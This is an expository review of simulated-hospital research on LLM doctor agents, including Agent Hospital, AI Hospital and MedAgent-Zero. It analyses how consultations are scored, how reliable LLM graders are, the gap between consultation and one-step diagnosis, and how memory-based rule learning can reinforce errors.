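Fan, Cong and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, which is a learned model of how a patient's state or a medical environment changes. They distinguish four claims that such a model might support. Each claim needs its own evidence plus all the evidence required for the claims before it.

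| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The patient will develop as forecast under usual care | Accurate forecasts for later patients from elsewhere, with reliable estimates of uncertainty |
| The patient will develop as forecast under a particular treatment | Predictions that change in the expected direction, and by the expected amount, when the treatment changes |
| One treatment would be better than another for this patient | A precisely stated causal question, checks for hidden differences between patients, and comparison with randomised trials |
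| Following the model's plan safely improves outcomes | A documented safety argument, staged trials on new patients, and monitoring after release |

Agent Hospital makes the second claim in its forecast but lacks evidence for the first. Mu and colleagues have evidence for part of the first claim, since their test patients were new but came from the same hospital. Lee and colleagues have some evidence for the second. A doctor agent that learned from simulated recoveries would be learning which treatment to prefer, so the third claim would have to be true of its simulator.

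Accurate forecasts under usual care don't show that a model can predict the effects of other treatments. Delphi-2M learned from the health histories of 0.4 million people in Britain, and researchers validated its forecasts on 1.9 million Danes without adjusting the model. That is strong evidence that it forecasts accurately under usual care, but it doesn't show what would have happened if doctors had treated those people differently. The review also describes an early simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers could use it to train a treatment strategy but couldn't verify the strategy there, because the records didn't show how the same patients would have done on other treatments.

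*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model in a simulator of sepsis patients. The language model proposes treatments, the simulator predicts the short-term physiological response, and the language model learns from the result. This is much closer to the popular description of Agent Hospital than Agent Hospital itself is. However, the language model can also learn the simulator's errors, particularly for treatments that real doctors rarely tried, because the records contain little data on them.

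Simulated outcomes can be checked against trial results, at least for narrow questions. HealthFormer, another model in the review, predicted how individual participants' biomarkers would change over six months in a nutrition trial whose data its developers had held back from training. The best precedent is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which is older and does not use a language model. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of automatic insulin control. Its developers had validated it extensively against clinical data, and the acceptance covers only these tests.

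### Cases that run over several visits

A simulation can also avoid forecasting by fixing the course of the illness in advance. Palepu and colleagues did this when they compared Google's AMIE with primary care physicians. Clinicians scripted three visits for each case, including how the symptoms would change, how the patient would respond to treatment and what later tests would show. Patient actors played every case twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician. Because the patient's next state comes from the script, a doctor who chose a useless drug at the first visit could still see the patient improve at the second.

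The scoring deals better with cases that have several good treatments, because the specialist physicians who judged each plan could consult a guideline-based reference plan but also give credit for a sound alternative. They rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 88% of first visits, against 74% for the comparison physicians. At the second visit, they rated its treatments appropriate in 85% of cases, against 71%. The differences in overall appropriateness at the later visits were not statistically significant. The cases also suited AMIE, since each had a definite answer based on published guidelines, which AMIE was designed to search.

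That version of AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now outdated. *ResidencyRL* (2026) used a related benchmark of 120 three-visit cases to test an agent before and after training in simulation. The agent's score for management reasoning, which includes adjusting a plan as the illness develops, rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, while its adherence to guidelines rose only from 84.2% to 86.7%. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients, and clinicians rated most of its 98 consultations favourably. Those ratings concern the quality of the conversation, so they aren't evidence that AMIE's treatment plans work.

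*Asclepius* (2026) tests its agents in the Clinical Environment Simulator, which, unlike scripted visits, can penalise a doctor for being slow. It simulates an emergency-department shift with several patients at once. Each patient has a hidden threshold for getting worse, vital signs change continuously, test results arrive after a delay, and complications develop in the meantime. A language model grades the agent from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness, and where it sent the patient next. The simulator computes each patient's decline from its own rules, so the grades are meaningful for real emergencies only to the extent that its thresholds and delays are realistic.

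*ClinEnv* (2026) replays real hospital stays in stages. At each stage, the doctor agent must question patient, nurse, laboratory and history agents before deciding what to do, and the program checks its decisions against the record. This avoids having to invent the illness or rely on a language model for grading. But the record shows only how the patient did on the treatment the real doctors chose, and an agent that chose a better treatment would lose marks.

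## Running and scoring a consultation: the AI Hospital experiment

AI Hospital doesn't simulate treatment, so Fan and colleagues score the doctor agent by comparing its final report with what the real doctors wrote about the same patient. Comparing GPT-4's scores with those for its one-step diagnoses of the same cases gives an estimate of how much worse a model does when it has to find the facts itself.

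### From opening complaint to final report

Every consultation follows the same procedure.

1. Opening complaint. The patient agent states its prepared complaint, which is all that the doctor agent knows at first.
2. Questions. The doctor agent asks about symptoms, past illnesses and habits. The patient agent's prompt tells it to answer in everyday language and as briefly as possible, and it may keep quiet about anything the doctor doesn't ask.
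3. Test requests. The patient agent takes each recommended test to the examiner agent and repeats the result to the doctor.
4. Ending. The consultation stops when the doctor agent gives its diagnosis, reasons and treatment plan, or after ten turns.
5. Report. The doctor agent writes up the case in five parts: symptoms, test results, diagnosis, reasons for the diagnosis, and treatment plan.

The examiner agent is supposed to refuse requests that name no test. Fan and colleagues tried 50 of these, such as one for the latest examination details, and it refused them all. A doctor agent therefore needs some idea of what might be wrong before it can learn anything from a test.

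Only the report is scored, so a doctor agent could question a patient well and still lose marks by summarising badly. This seems to be rare, since human reviewers who compared four models' reports with the conversations scored their consistency at 98 to 100 out of 100.

### Two ways to mark a report

In the main method, GPT-4 reads the report beside the original record and grades each of the five parts from 1 to 4. For the diagnosis, 4 means that it agrees completely with the record, 3 that it is largely right, 2 that it is partly right but contains errors, and 1 that it is completely wrong. Fan and colleagues then rescale the grades to run from 0 to 100:

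score = 100 × (grade − 1) / 3.

The four grades are therefore worth 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. An average of 29 mixes complete failures with partly correct answers, so it doesn't mean that the doctor agent got 29% of its diagnoses right.

The grades for reasons and treatment also depend on the grade for diagnosis. According to the grading prompt given to GPT-4, the reasons and treatment will inevitably agree poorly with the record if the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor agent that misses the disease therefore loses marks on all three parts for one mistake, so the low scores are not separate findings.

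The other method uses no grades. Fan and colleagues extract the names of diseases from the report and the record, and match each name to its code in ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Different names for the same disease then count as the same answer. They calculate three figures from the overlap:

- Precision is the share of the diseases named by the doctor agent that are in the record.
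- Recall is the share of the diseases in the record that the doctor agent named.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose a record lists diabetes, high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, and the doctor agent diagnoses diabetes and gout. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3, and its F1 is 0.4, or 40 on a 100-point scale. In an earlier version of their paper, Fan and colleagues say that they scored only diseases this way because they had no comparable tools for matching symptoms and tests.

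### What GPT-4 lost by having to ask

These results are now history, since they come from models of 2023, but later work still measures itself against them.

| GPT-4's score | Consultation | One-step diagnosis | Consultation as a share of one-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.36 | 58.89 | 49.9% |
| Reasons for the diagnosis | 30.76 | 66.59 | 46.2% |
| Treatment plan | 26.93 | 53.16 | 50.7% |
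| Precision | 50.26 | 58.97 | 85.2% |
| Recall | 21.64 | 38.90 | 55.6% |
| F1 | 30.26 | 46.88 | 64.5% |

Fan and colleagues write that models in consultation achieved less than 50% of the one-step score on diagnosis, reasons and treatment. GPT-4 was below 50% on diagnosis and reasons, but slightly above it on treatment and well above it on F1. They put an uncertainty of about 2.6 points on each of GPT-4's three graded consultation scores, so the margins around 50% mean little and "about half" is a fair description of the graded results.

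Even the figure of "half" depends on where the scale starts. On the original scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4's average grade for diagnosis was 1.88 in consultation, which is 68% of the 2.77 it got in one step. The loss is easier to interpret as a drop of nearly one grade, on a scale where the worst and best reports are three grades apart.

In consultation, GPT-4 lost marks mostly for diseases that it never mentioned. It named an average of 1.52 diseases per patient, compared with 2.30 when it had the complete file. Combined with the precision and recall, these counts imply that the average record lists about 3.5 diseases, of which GPT-4 found about 0.8 in consultation and 1.4 with the file. Its precision fell much less than its recall, as one would expect if it stopped looking after finding an explanation for the opening complaint.

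Fan and colleagues call the one-step score an upper bound. Even with every symptom and test result, GPT-4 fell 41 points short of full marks on diagnosis, and it lost a further 30 points when it had to consult. They ran one-step diagnosis only with GPT-4, so the gap between one-step and consultation scores is unknown for the other models. In consultation, those models' diagnosis scores ranged from 19.50 for Baichuan-13B to 26.46 for Qwen-Max. The larger version of HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model that had passed several Chinese licensing exams, scored only 25.20.

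The one-step score may also be too generous, because doctors usually finish a record after they know the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) used emergency admissions to an American hospital to measure how much this hindsight helps. Four language models picked the right diagnosis group out of 50 for 25.4% of patients when they read what the hospital knew on arrival. The figure rose to 39.7% with summaries of the kind that simulations use and to 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary. Removing the names of diseases left the difference unchanged. Some of the difference is legitimate, since the arrival data lacked the history that a doctor would take at the bedside. AI Hospital's patient agent also answers from a retrospective record, but it releases only what the doctor agent asks for, while the one-step model gets every helpful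 detail at once.

### Where the failures came from

Doctors reviewed 219 consultations in which GPT-4's diagnosis had received the lowest grade, and Fan and colleagues sorted the errors into three groups.

| Error | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a necessary test | 99 | 45% | Missing gallstones because it never ordered an abdominal ultrasound |
| Ignoring what a symptom might be linked to | 52 | 24% | Treating a swollen foot without considering diabetes |
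| Judging wrongly from fairly complete information | 68 | 31% | |

The consultation had therefore gone wrong before the final judgement in 151 of the 219 cases (69%). This is consistent with GPT-4's scores for gathering information, which were 69.03 for symptoms but only 40.83 for tests.

The 69% probably overstates how many of these failures better questions would have prevented. Ignoring a link between symptoms is partly a failure of reasoning, even if it leads the doctor agent to skip the next question. GPT-4 might also have misinterpreted the result of a missing test, and its one-step score suggests that it often would have. The review covers only complete failures, so it doesn't explain the cases in which GPT-4 found one disease and overlooked two others.

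Fan and colleagues also examined whether systems that gather information well also diagnose well. They took the average scores of 11 systems (seven single doctor agents, three groups of doctor agents that conferred, and one-step GPT-4) and fitted straight lines to predict the scores for diagnosis, reasons and treatment from the scores for symptoms and tests. All the lines slope upwards. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation between the test score and the diagnosis score is 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line.

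One-step GPT-4 strongly influences that correlation. Its test score is 100 by definition, because it received all the results, and the next highest score is 52.70. Among the seven single doctor agents, the correlation is 0.79. That is still high, but seven averages are very little data, and they don't directly show whether a given patient would have got a better diagnosis after one more question.

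The correlation could also arise because more capable models both ask better questions and reason better from the answers, even if the questions themselves make no difference. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that reasoning matters separately. Their test scores were almost identical, at 40.63 and 40.83, and their symptom scores were within three points of each other, but GPT-4 scored 5.5 points higher on diagnosis.

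To find out whether better questioning causes better diagnosis, researchers have to change the questioner and keep the diagnosing model the same. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, did this with 1,000 cases they had split into single facts. One model asked the questions and ordered the tests. Another organised the findings, made the diagnosis and had the questioner gather more evidence if there was too little.

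| Model that asks | Model that diagnoses | Share of facts found | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 27.1% |

With GPT-5-mini making the diagnosis, a questioner that found more facts raised accuracy by 6.7 points. This is much better evidence that finding more facts improves diagnosis than the lines through Fan and colleagues' averages. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made the diagnosis, a similar increase in facts raised accuracy by only half a point, apparently because the model couldn't use the extra information. But Qwen2.5-7B was the better questioner when GPT-5-mini checked its work, so skill at asking questions and skill at diagnosing don't necessarily go together.

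*MedDDC-Eval* (2026) uses the same idea for scoring. It gives every doctor agent's consultations to one fixed model for diagnosis, so any difference in accuracy must come from the questioning. AI Hospital's scores for symptoms and tests measure only how much of the record the doctor agent recovered, which can include many facts that don't help distinguish one disease from another.

### How far to trust the graders

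A language model that grades other language models may unfairly favour some of them. Fan and colleagues checked GPT-4's grades by having physicians grade a sample of 50 cases on the same scale. They report that the average grades differed by no more than 4 points, but their table shows one larger difference, of 4.66 points, for the reasons behind GPT-4's diagnoses.

Averages can match even if the graders disagree about individual reports. In a sample of 50, moving one report by one grade changes the average by only two-thirds of a point, and a report that GPT-4 marks too high can cancel out one it marks too low. The check would have been more informative if Fan and colleagues had published how often the physicians and GPT-4 gave the same report the same grade.

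The check is good enough for the main result. The physicians and GPT-4 both gave one-step diagnosis an average of 59.33, and their averages for GPT-4's consultations were around 25, within two points of each other. A grading error of 4 points can't explain the gap of more than 30 points between them, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar models. In this sample, both the physicians and GPT-4 rated Qwen-Max's diagnoses above GPT-4's, although GPT-4's scored higher on the full set of cases.

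Fan and colleagues then repeated the grading with two other models. The size of the gap depended on the grader. GPT-4's consultation score for diagnosis was 61% of its one-step score when Qwen-Max graded and 47% when DeepSeek did. They also report that Qwen-Max tended to give its own output higher marks, a known risk when a model grades itself.

The figures are only weak evidence of self-preference. Qwen-Max gave itself 31.49 for diagnosis, compared with 26.46 from GPT-4, but it raised GPT-3.5's score by more, from 23.90 to 30.63. The results may also contain a copying error, because the rows for Qwen-Max and Wenxin-4 are identical for tests, diagnosis, reasons and treatment, and differ only slightly for symptoms. Self-preference is still a good reason to choose a grader that isn't among the models under test, such as DeepSeek, but this experiment doesn't establish how strong the preference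 is.

A grader can also be too weak to judge the answers it is given. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine*, warn that GPT-4 may be unreliable when it judges a more capable model. Grading is easier than diagnosing because the grader can compare the report with a written record, but it still has to recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the record.

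Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, checked their grader more thoroughly. Three resident physicians independently judged whether the diagnosis was correct in 300 consultations. The researchers used 100 of these to finalise the grading prompt, then froze it and tested it on the other 200. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict in 88% to 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.70 and 0.80. This test compared verdicts on individual consultations, which can't be done with AI Hospital's averages, but judging a diagnosis right or wrong is easier than choosing among four grades.

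### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Xie and colleagues ran AI Hospital with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and found almost no improvement over GPT-4. The model scored 45.1 on diagnosis, against 44.2 for GPT-4, and was slightly worse at choosing tests, although it had led GPT-4 by 15.5 points on MedQA. Some of its replies mixed languages, which may have lowered its score in a simulation that runs in Chinese. GPT-4's 44.2 is also about 15 points higher than in the original experiment, so comparing scores from separate runs is risky.

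*Empowering Medical Multi-Agents with Clinical Consultation Flow for Dynamic Diagnosis* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same 506 records with GPT-4o as the grader. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36.56 on diagnosis and had an F1 of 33.18, while GPT-4 scored 31.56 on diagnosis. Most of the ordinary consultations lasted four or five turns, so the ten-turn limit rarely cut them short. When the program led Qwen-Max through set stages of questioning, testing and diagnosis, the most common length rose to eight turns. Qwen-Max's score for tests rose from 35.24 to 63.31, and its score for diagnosis from 32.87 to 49.80.

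That last score is 85% of GPT-4's one-step result, but the comparison doesn't show how far Qwen-Max still falls short of its own one-step diagnosis. Wang and colleagues took the one-step score from the original experiment, which used an older model and an older grader. Qwen-Max might well have scored more than 58.89 if it had received the complete files. Their result does show that a more persistent doctor agent gets much better marks.

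For a fair measurement, the same model must diagnose the same cases both ways. Long and colleagues did this with up to 16 turns and a separate agent for test results, much as in AI Hospital. Mohamed and colleagues allowed up to 20 turns with a patient agent but no examiner agent. The table's figures for the newer models are percentages of correct diagnoses, while AI Hospital's are average grades, so the shares in the last column are only roughly comparable.

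| Model | Cases | Source | One-step | Consultation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chinese medical records | Fan and colleagues | 58.9 | 29.4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | Exam questions | Long and colleagues | 97.5 | 78.0 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | Hospital records | Long and colleagues | 64.0 | 47.0 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Rare diseases | Long and colleagues | 75.0 | 37.0 | 49% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Exam and journal cases | Mohamed and colleagues | 72.0 | 41.9 | 58% |
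| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exam and journal cases | Mohamed and colleagues | 63.5 | 24.7 | 39% |

The gap has not closed for any of these models. GPT-5 keeps most of its accuracy on exam questions, where a few typical facts are often enough for a diagnosis, but loses half its accuracy on rare diseases. Stronger models than GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 are now available, so the gap may be smaller today. *MedConsultBench* (2026) tested 19 models on cases from Chinese online consultations and also found that their medical knowledge was much better than their ability to use it with a patient.

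Mohamed and colleagues left the answer options out of both sides of the comparison, unlike AgentClinic. Removing the options alone lowered the models' scores by 10 to 26 points, and all 15 models lost another 13 to 39 points in consultation. Longer consultations wouldn't have helped much, because accuracy usually levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

They also reviewed 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and their findings differ from those of the AI Hospital review. The most common error, in 40% of the failures, was hedging or recommending further investigation when the model already had enough evidence. In 30%, the model failed to ask the decisive questions. Their categories differ from Fan and colleagues', and one consultation could fall under several, but the results suggest that newer doctor agents also have trouble committing to a diagnosis.

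On 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patients, three resident physicians averaged 48% correct in about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% in about twelve. The patient agent could evidently give a skilled questioner more information than the models obtained. The five models included GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash but none of the leading models of 2026. The physicians didn't also diagnose the cases from complete files, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lost by having to ask for information.

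In *TeleMedBench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, but without a one-step comparison. Their doctor agents had to make sound clinical decisions, communicate well and use the consultation software correctly in the same case, which is a stricter standard than a correct diagnosis. The best agent met all three requirements in 23.4% of 579 cases. Several models made good clinical decisions but failed on their use of the software. Models that asked more questions tended to make better decisions but also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. The researchers caution that this correlation doesn't prove that the extra questions caused either result.

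Models don't always become less accurate when they have to gather the facts themselves. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) compared GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout on the records of 100 patients. On diagnosis, all three did better when they searched the record themselves than when they received the relevant parts and answered at once. Their F1 scores, weighted by disease severity, were 0.14 to 0.34 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. These agents could search written records within a limit of 40 actions, whereas a doctor agent in AI Hospital has to get the history from a patient who gives short answers and volunteers little.

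## Learning from right and wrong answers: the MedAgent-Zero method

A doctor agent in AI Hospital starts every consultation with the same knowledge, no matter how many patients it has seen. MedAgent-Zero, Agent Hospital's learning method, lets a doctor agent draw on earlier patients through its case base and experience base. Li and colleagues published the method in May 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The two versions test new rules differently and cover very different numbers of diseases, so their results should be considered separately.

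### The steps for each practice patient

1. Question. The program writes a prompt that gives the doctor agent its role, the facts it may know about the patient, and a list of possible answers.
2. Retrieval. The program searches the case base for similar patients and the experience base for relevant rules, and adds the best matches to the prompt.
3. Answer. The base model chooses an answer and gives its reasons.
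4. Comparison. The program compares the answer with the one in the patient's hidden record.
5. Saving a correct case. If the two agree, the program adds the question and answer to the case base and moves on to the next patient.
6. Writing a rule. If they disagree, the doctor agent sees its own answer beside the correct one and writes a rule for avoiding the mistake in future.
7. Testing the rule. The doctor agent answers a question with the new rule in its prompt.
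8. Keeping or discarding it. If the answer is right, the rule goes into the experience base. If not, the program throws the rule away.

None of these steps changes the base model, which was GPT-3.5 for the simulated patients. Everything the doctor agent learns is therefore ordinary text, which a human doctor could read, correct or add to. But when researchers use a company's model, the company can change it. During a run of 50,000 patients, Li and colleagues noticed a slight shift in the trend at around 30,000 and suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5.

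Step 5 stores only the practice patients that the doctor agent got right, although the program knows the right answer for every patient and could store them all. The case base therefore fills up first with patients the base model could already handle. GPT-3.5 initially recognised only 9% of patients with rheumatic heart disease, so about 91% of them would not have been stored. A patient with unusual symptoms is also less likely to be stored than a typical patient with the same disease. The rules are supposed to make up for this, but many mistakes never produce a rule.

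In the January 2025 version, the doctor agents also learn by reading. A language model turns medical documents into multiple-choice questions, and the program adds the questions to the case base in the same format as the patient cases. Li and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement on simulated patients came from reading rather than practice.

Nobody labels the practice cases by hand, but the method still involves a little manual work. The doctor agents write rules in many formats, which distorts retrieval, so Li and colleagues have the rules rewritten in a common format, following examples they selected manually.

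### Finding similar patients

The program can't search for similar patients by matching words, because two people may describe the same symptom differently. Instead, an embedding model converts each question into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The program then compares the new question *q* with each stored question *s* by cosine similarity:

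cos(*q*, *s*) = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| × |*s*|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths ensures that only their directions matter. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

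The program ranks the stored questions by this number and takes the top few. In tests on MedQA, three cases and four rules gave the best results. Adding more cases lowered accuracy, probably because the extra ones were less relevant and interfered with the model's reasoning.

Li and colleagues prefer a separate case base for each task. The one for choosing tests stores symptoms, while the one for diagnosis stores symptoms and test results. For Kenneth Morgan, the resident with shingles, the closest match is case 05872, Jason Huddleston, who had a similar history, symptoms and test results and whom the doctor agent had correctly diagnosed with shingles. The stored case is much more informative here than the most relevant rule, which is only that people over 50 are likely to get the disease.

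The program retrieves rules the same way it retrieves cases, by comparing the new patient with the question that led to the rule rather than with the rule itself. It may therefore rarely retrieve a broadly useful rule that came from an unusual patient, and it may retrieve a narrow rule for patients to whom the rule doesn't apply.

Searching by similarity also works poorly when one detail decides the diagnosis. Patients with influenza A and influenza B can have the same fever, cough and aching muscles, and their records may differ only in one line of a test report. The vectors for those records will be almost identical, so the search could easily return rules about the wrong type of influenza. A doctor agent that followed those rules would make a mistake it might have avoided without them.

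Li and colleagues therefore added a check of whether the retrieved rules would help with the current patient before the doctor agent uses them. This should remove rules that merely sound relevant. However, the base model probably makes this judgement, in which case it needs some of the knowledge that the rule was meant to supply. Li and colleagues describe the check only for rules, so a misleading case could still reach the prompt.

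### A patient with a dry cough

In an example from the first version, the doctor agent uses its memory as it makes three decisions about a patient who has had a dry cough for two weeks.

The doctor agent first chooses one of the sixteen tests. The retrieved cases are earlier patients with similar symptoms and the tests that counted as correct for them, so the agent can often choose the same test.

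The doctor agent now also has a test result and must diagnose the patient with one of eight respiratory diseases. A rule retrieved for this patient names chronic bronchitis. Such a rule can settle the diagnosis almost by itself, since the doctor agent only has to find the same name on its list.

To choose a treatment, the doctor agent has to judge how ill the patient is, and the name of the disease doesn't help much with that. The most similar stored patients may have had the same disease at a different severity.

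The rule is also questionable as medicine. Doctors usually define chronic bronchitis as a cough that brings up phlegm on most days for at least three months a year, two years in a row. A dry cough that began two weeks ago fits neither part of that definition. A real doctor would more likely suspect a recent infection, asthma, acid reflux or a side effect of a blood pressure drug. Because the doctor agent has only eight diseases to choose from, chronic bronchitis may still be the answer that the simulation counts as correct. The agent could then learn a rule that works well on simulated patients but badly on real ones.

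### Why a rule needs testing on other patients

In the May 2024 version, the doctor agent tested each new rule on the case it came from. For example, it might mistake a patient's chronic bronchitis for asthma. The program shows it the correct answer, and it writes a rule that a patient like this has chronic bronchitis. It then sees the same patient again, with the rule in its prompt, and answers "chronic bronchitis", so the rule passes.

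This test is very unlikely to reject a rule that names the disease, because the doctor agent wrote the rule after seeing the answer. Such a rule would pass even if the symptoms it lists had nothing to do with chronic bronchitis. The test removes some bad rules, such as those too vague to change the answer and those the base model ignores. But it can't distinguish rules that apply to a disease in general from rules that only describe one patient.

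It also can't catch a mistake in the hidden record. Suppose a doctor agent diagnosed COVID-19 in the patient who tested positive for the virus but whose record lists a severe common cold. It would have to explain why it was wrong, and might write that a positive virus test can mean a severe cold. When it saw the same patient again, this rule would lead it to the answer in the record, so the rule would be added to the experience base. The search would then retrieve the rule for similar patients, including those who really had COVID-19.

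Li and colleagues describe a better test in the appendix of the January 2025 version. They test each rule on questions and answers from example cases in medical documents, and discard it if it leads to a wrong diagnosis. But in the main text, they still write that they keep a rule if the doctor agent can use it to treat "the patient agent" successfully, which sounds like the old test. The method may use both tests, one after the other.

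Testing on other questions makes it much harder for a rule to pass by repeating one patient's answer. The rule about positive virus tests would probably fail, because medical documents would contradict it. But the published description leaves out important details, such as how many questions each rule must pass and how the program ensures that the questions are relevant. If a rule about chronic bronchitis is tested on a question about a broken wrist, the doctor agent will probably ignore the rule and answer correctly, which would appear to confirm it. A fairer test would ask the same relevant questions with and without the rule, and keep it only if it improved the answers.

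*MedZERO* (2026) does more to prevent circular evidence. One agent invents medical questions along with small facts about them, and a second agent tries to answer the questions. While the first agent is in training, the second may look up facts from earlier batches but not from the current one. The program then deletes these temporary facts. To build a permanent store, the first agent generates new questions and facts, and the program keeps those for which between 30% and 80% of the second agent's usable answers agree. These steps prevent a fact from supporting the question it was generated with, but a false fact can still enter the permanent store because the filter measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are correct.

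Experiments with MedEvoEval suggest that a memory helps a doctor agent more on cases it has seen before than on new ones. Zhang gave an agent a memory of short rules drawn from its successes and failures, much as in MedAgent-Zero. On 500 cases, the agent got 9.2% of diagnoses fully right without a memory, 13.6% on its first pass with one, and 34.2% on its third pass through the same cases. On 200 new cases, the full memory raised the figure only from 26.0% to 29.5%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

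### Results of the first version

Li and colleagues gave the first version's doctor agent 10,000 practice patients and tested it on another 500. Before practice, GPT-3.5 scored below 40% on all three tasks. *"Agent Hospital" lets medical AI learn by treating thousands of sim patients*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, quotes the best accuracies the doctor agent reached after practice.

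| Task | Possible answers | Expected from guessing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a test | 16 | 6% | 88% |
| Diagnosis | 8 | 13% | 95.6% |
| Choosing a treatment plan | 3 | 33% | 77.6% |

Treatment had the fewest possible answers but the lowest score, most likely because severity is a matter of degree. Influenza and asthma are different diseases, but a language model has to decide where moderate influenza becomes severe, and it may not decide the same way for every patient. The doctor agent would then learn from similar cases with contradictory answers.

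If mistakes on the three tasks were independent, the doctor agent would make all three decisions correctly for only about 65% of patients. Li and colleagues scored each task separately, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The simulated doctors were more accurate at diagnosis than at choosing tests, which suggests that choosing the wrong test often did not prevent a correct diagnosis. On a real ward, a doctor who ordered the wrong test would have less information for making the diagnosis.

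### Results across 21 departments

In the January 2025 version, each of the 21 departments had its own doctor agent, with 20,000 practice patients and 200 test patients. Average diagnostic accuracy rose from 76.98% to 95.31%, and accuracy in choosing medical tests rose from 66.14% to 98.76%. Wrong diagnoses fell from 967 to 197 among the 4,200 test patients.

The table shows the four departments with the lowest final accuracy in diagnosis, and three others for comparison.

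| Department | Tests before | Tests after | Diagnosis before | Diagnosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | 71.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| Neurology | 84.5% | 99.0% | 74.5% | 88.0% |
| Oncology | 88.0% | 100% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| Respiratory | 61.0% | 97.0% | 63.5% | 92.0% |
| Urology | 59.0% | 100% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Psychiatry | 23.5% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Haematology | 88.5% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100% |

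The immunology doctor agent still misdiagnosed one patient in eight after 20,000 practice cases, even though it chose the right test every time. It apparently had the information it needed but couldn't always tell the diseases apart. This may be because many immune diseases share symptoms such as joint pain, rashes and tiredness, and several share antibodies, though Li and colleagues don't discuss the reasons. With 200 test patients per department, each of these figures is uncertain by about four or five percentage points, so the order of the weakest four departments is unreliable.

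The psychiatry doctor agent improved most at choosing tests, from 23.5% to 99.5%. GPT-3.5 probably began by choosing reasonable tests that didn't match the hidden record, and the doctor agent then learned which ones would. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have known so little about psychiatric tests, and it is even less likely that experienced psychiatrists would agree with one another 99.5% of the time. Seven departments reached 100%, which also suggests that the simulation's choice of test is very predictable.

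The results for single diseases are less reliable than those for whole departments. With 339 diseases spread over 21 departments, a department's test set of 200 patients would average only about 12 patients per disease. The most striking result is for rheumatic heart disease, where accuracy rose from 9% to 82%, which would match an increase from one to nine correct diagnoses out of 11. For most departments, Li and colleagues also show only the five diseases for which accuracy improved most, so readers can't see where it improved little or got worse.

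### Temporary drops and mistakes that teach nothing

Most of the improvement came early. In cardiology and nephrology, accuracy rose quickly over the first 2,000 patients. For the respiratory doctor agent that saw 50,000 patients, diagnostic accuracy started at about 66%, then rose steeply over the first 10,000 patients and slowly after that.

Accuracy did not always rise as the memory grew. Li and colleagues measured it over each successive group of 1,000 patients and found a marked drop in cardiology between 12,000 and 14,000 patients. They suspect that the doctor agent had accepted some unhelpful rules. The method's basic steps include no way to remove an accepted rule that later does harm. Instead, better rules seem to gradually displace it from the prompt, which has room for only a few. A hospital using such a system would want to find the bad rule straight away, without waiting for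 another few thousand patients.

Many mistakes also led to no usable rule. Li and colleagues counted wrong answers and accepted rules in the respiratory department over the 50,000 patients, and there were always fewer rules than mistakes. Diagnosis produced more mistakes than the choice of test but fewer accepted rules, perhaps because it is harder to explain in a sentence why one disease is more likely than another.

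When the doctor agent gets a patient wrong and its rule fails the test, neither store keeps anything from that patient, so the next patient with the same problem may well be misdiagnosed for the same reason. The method is therefore least likely to learn from the hardest patients.

The growth of the experience base slowed over time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that new and valid rules become harder to find, and compare it to human learning. A simpler explanation is that a doctor agent that makes fewer mistakes has fewer occasions to write a rule. Comparing the share of mistakes that led to an accepted rule early and late in the run would show which explanation is right.

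### What makes the tasks easier than practice

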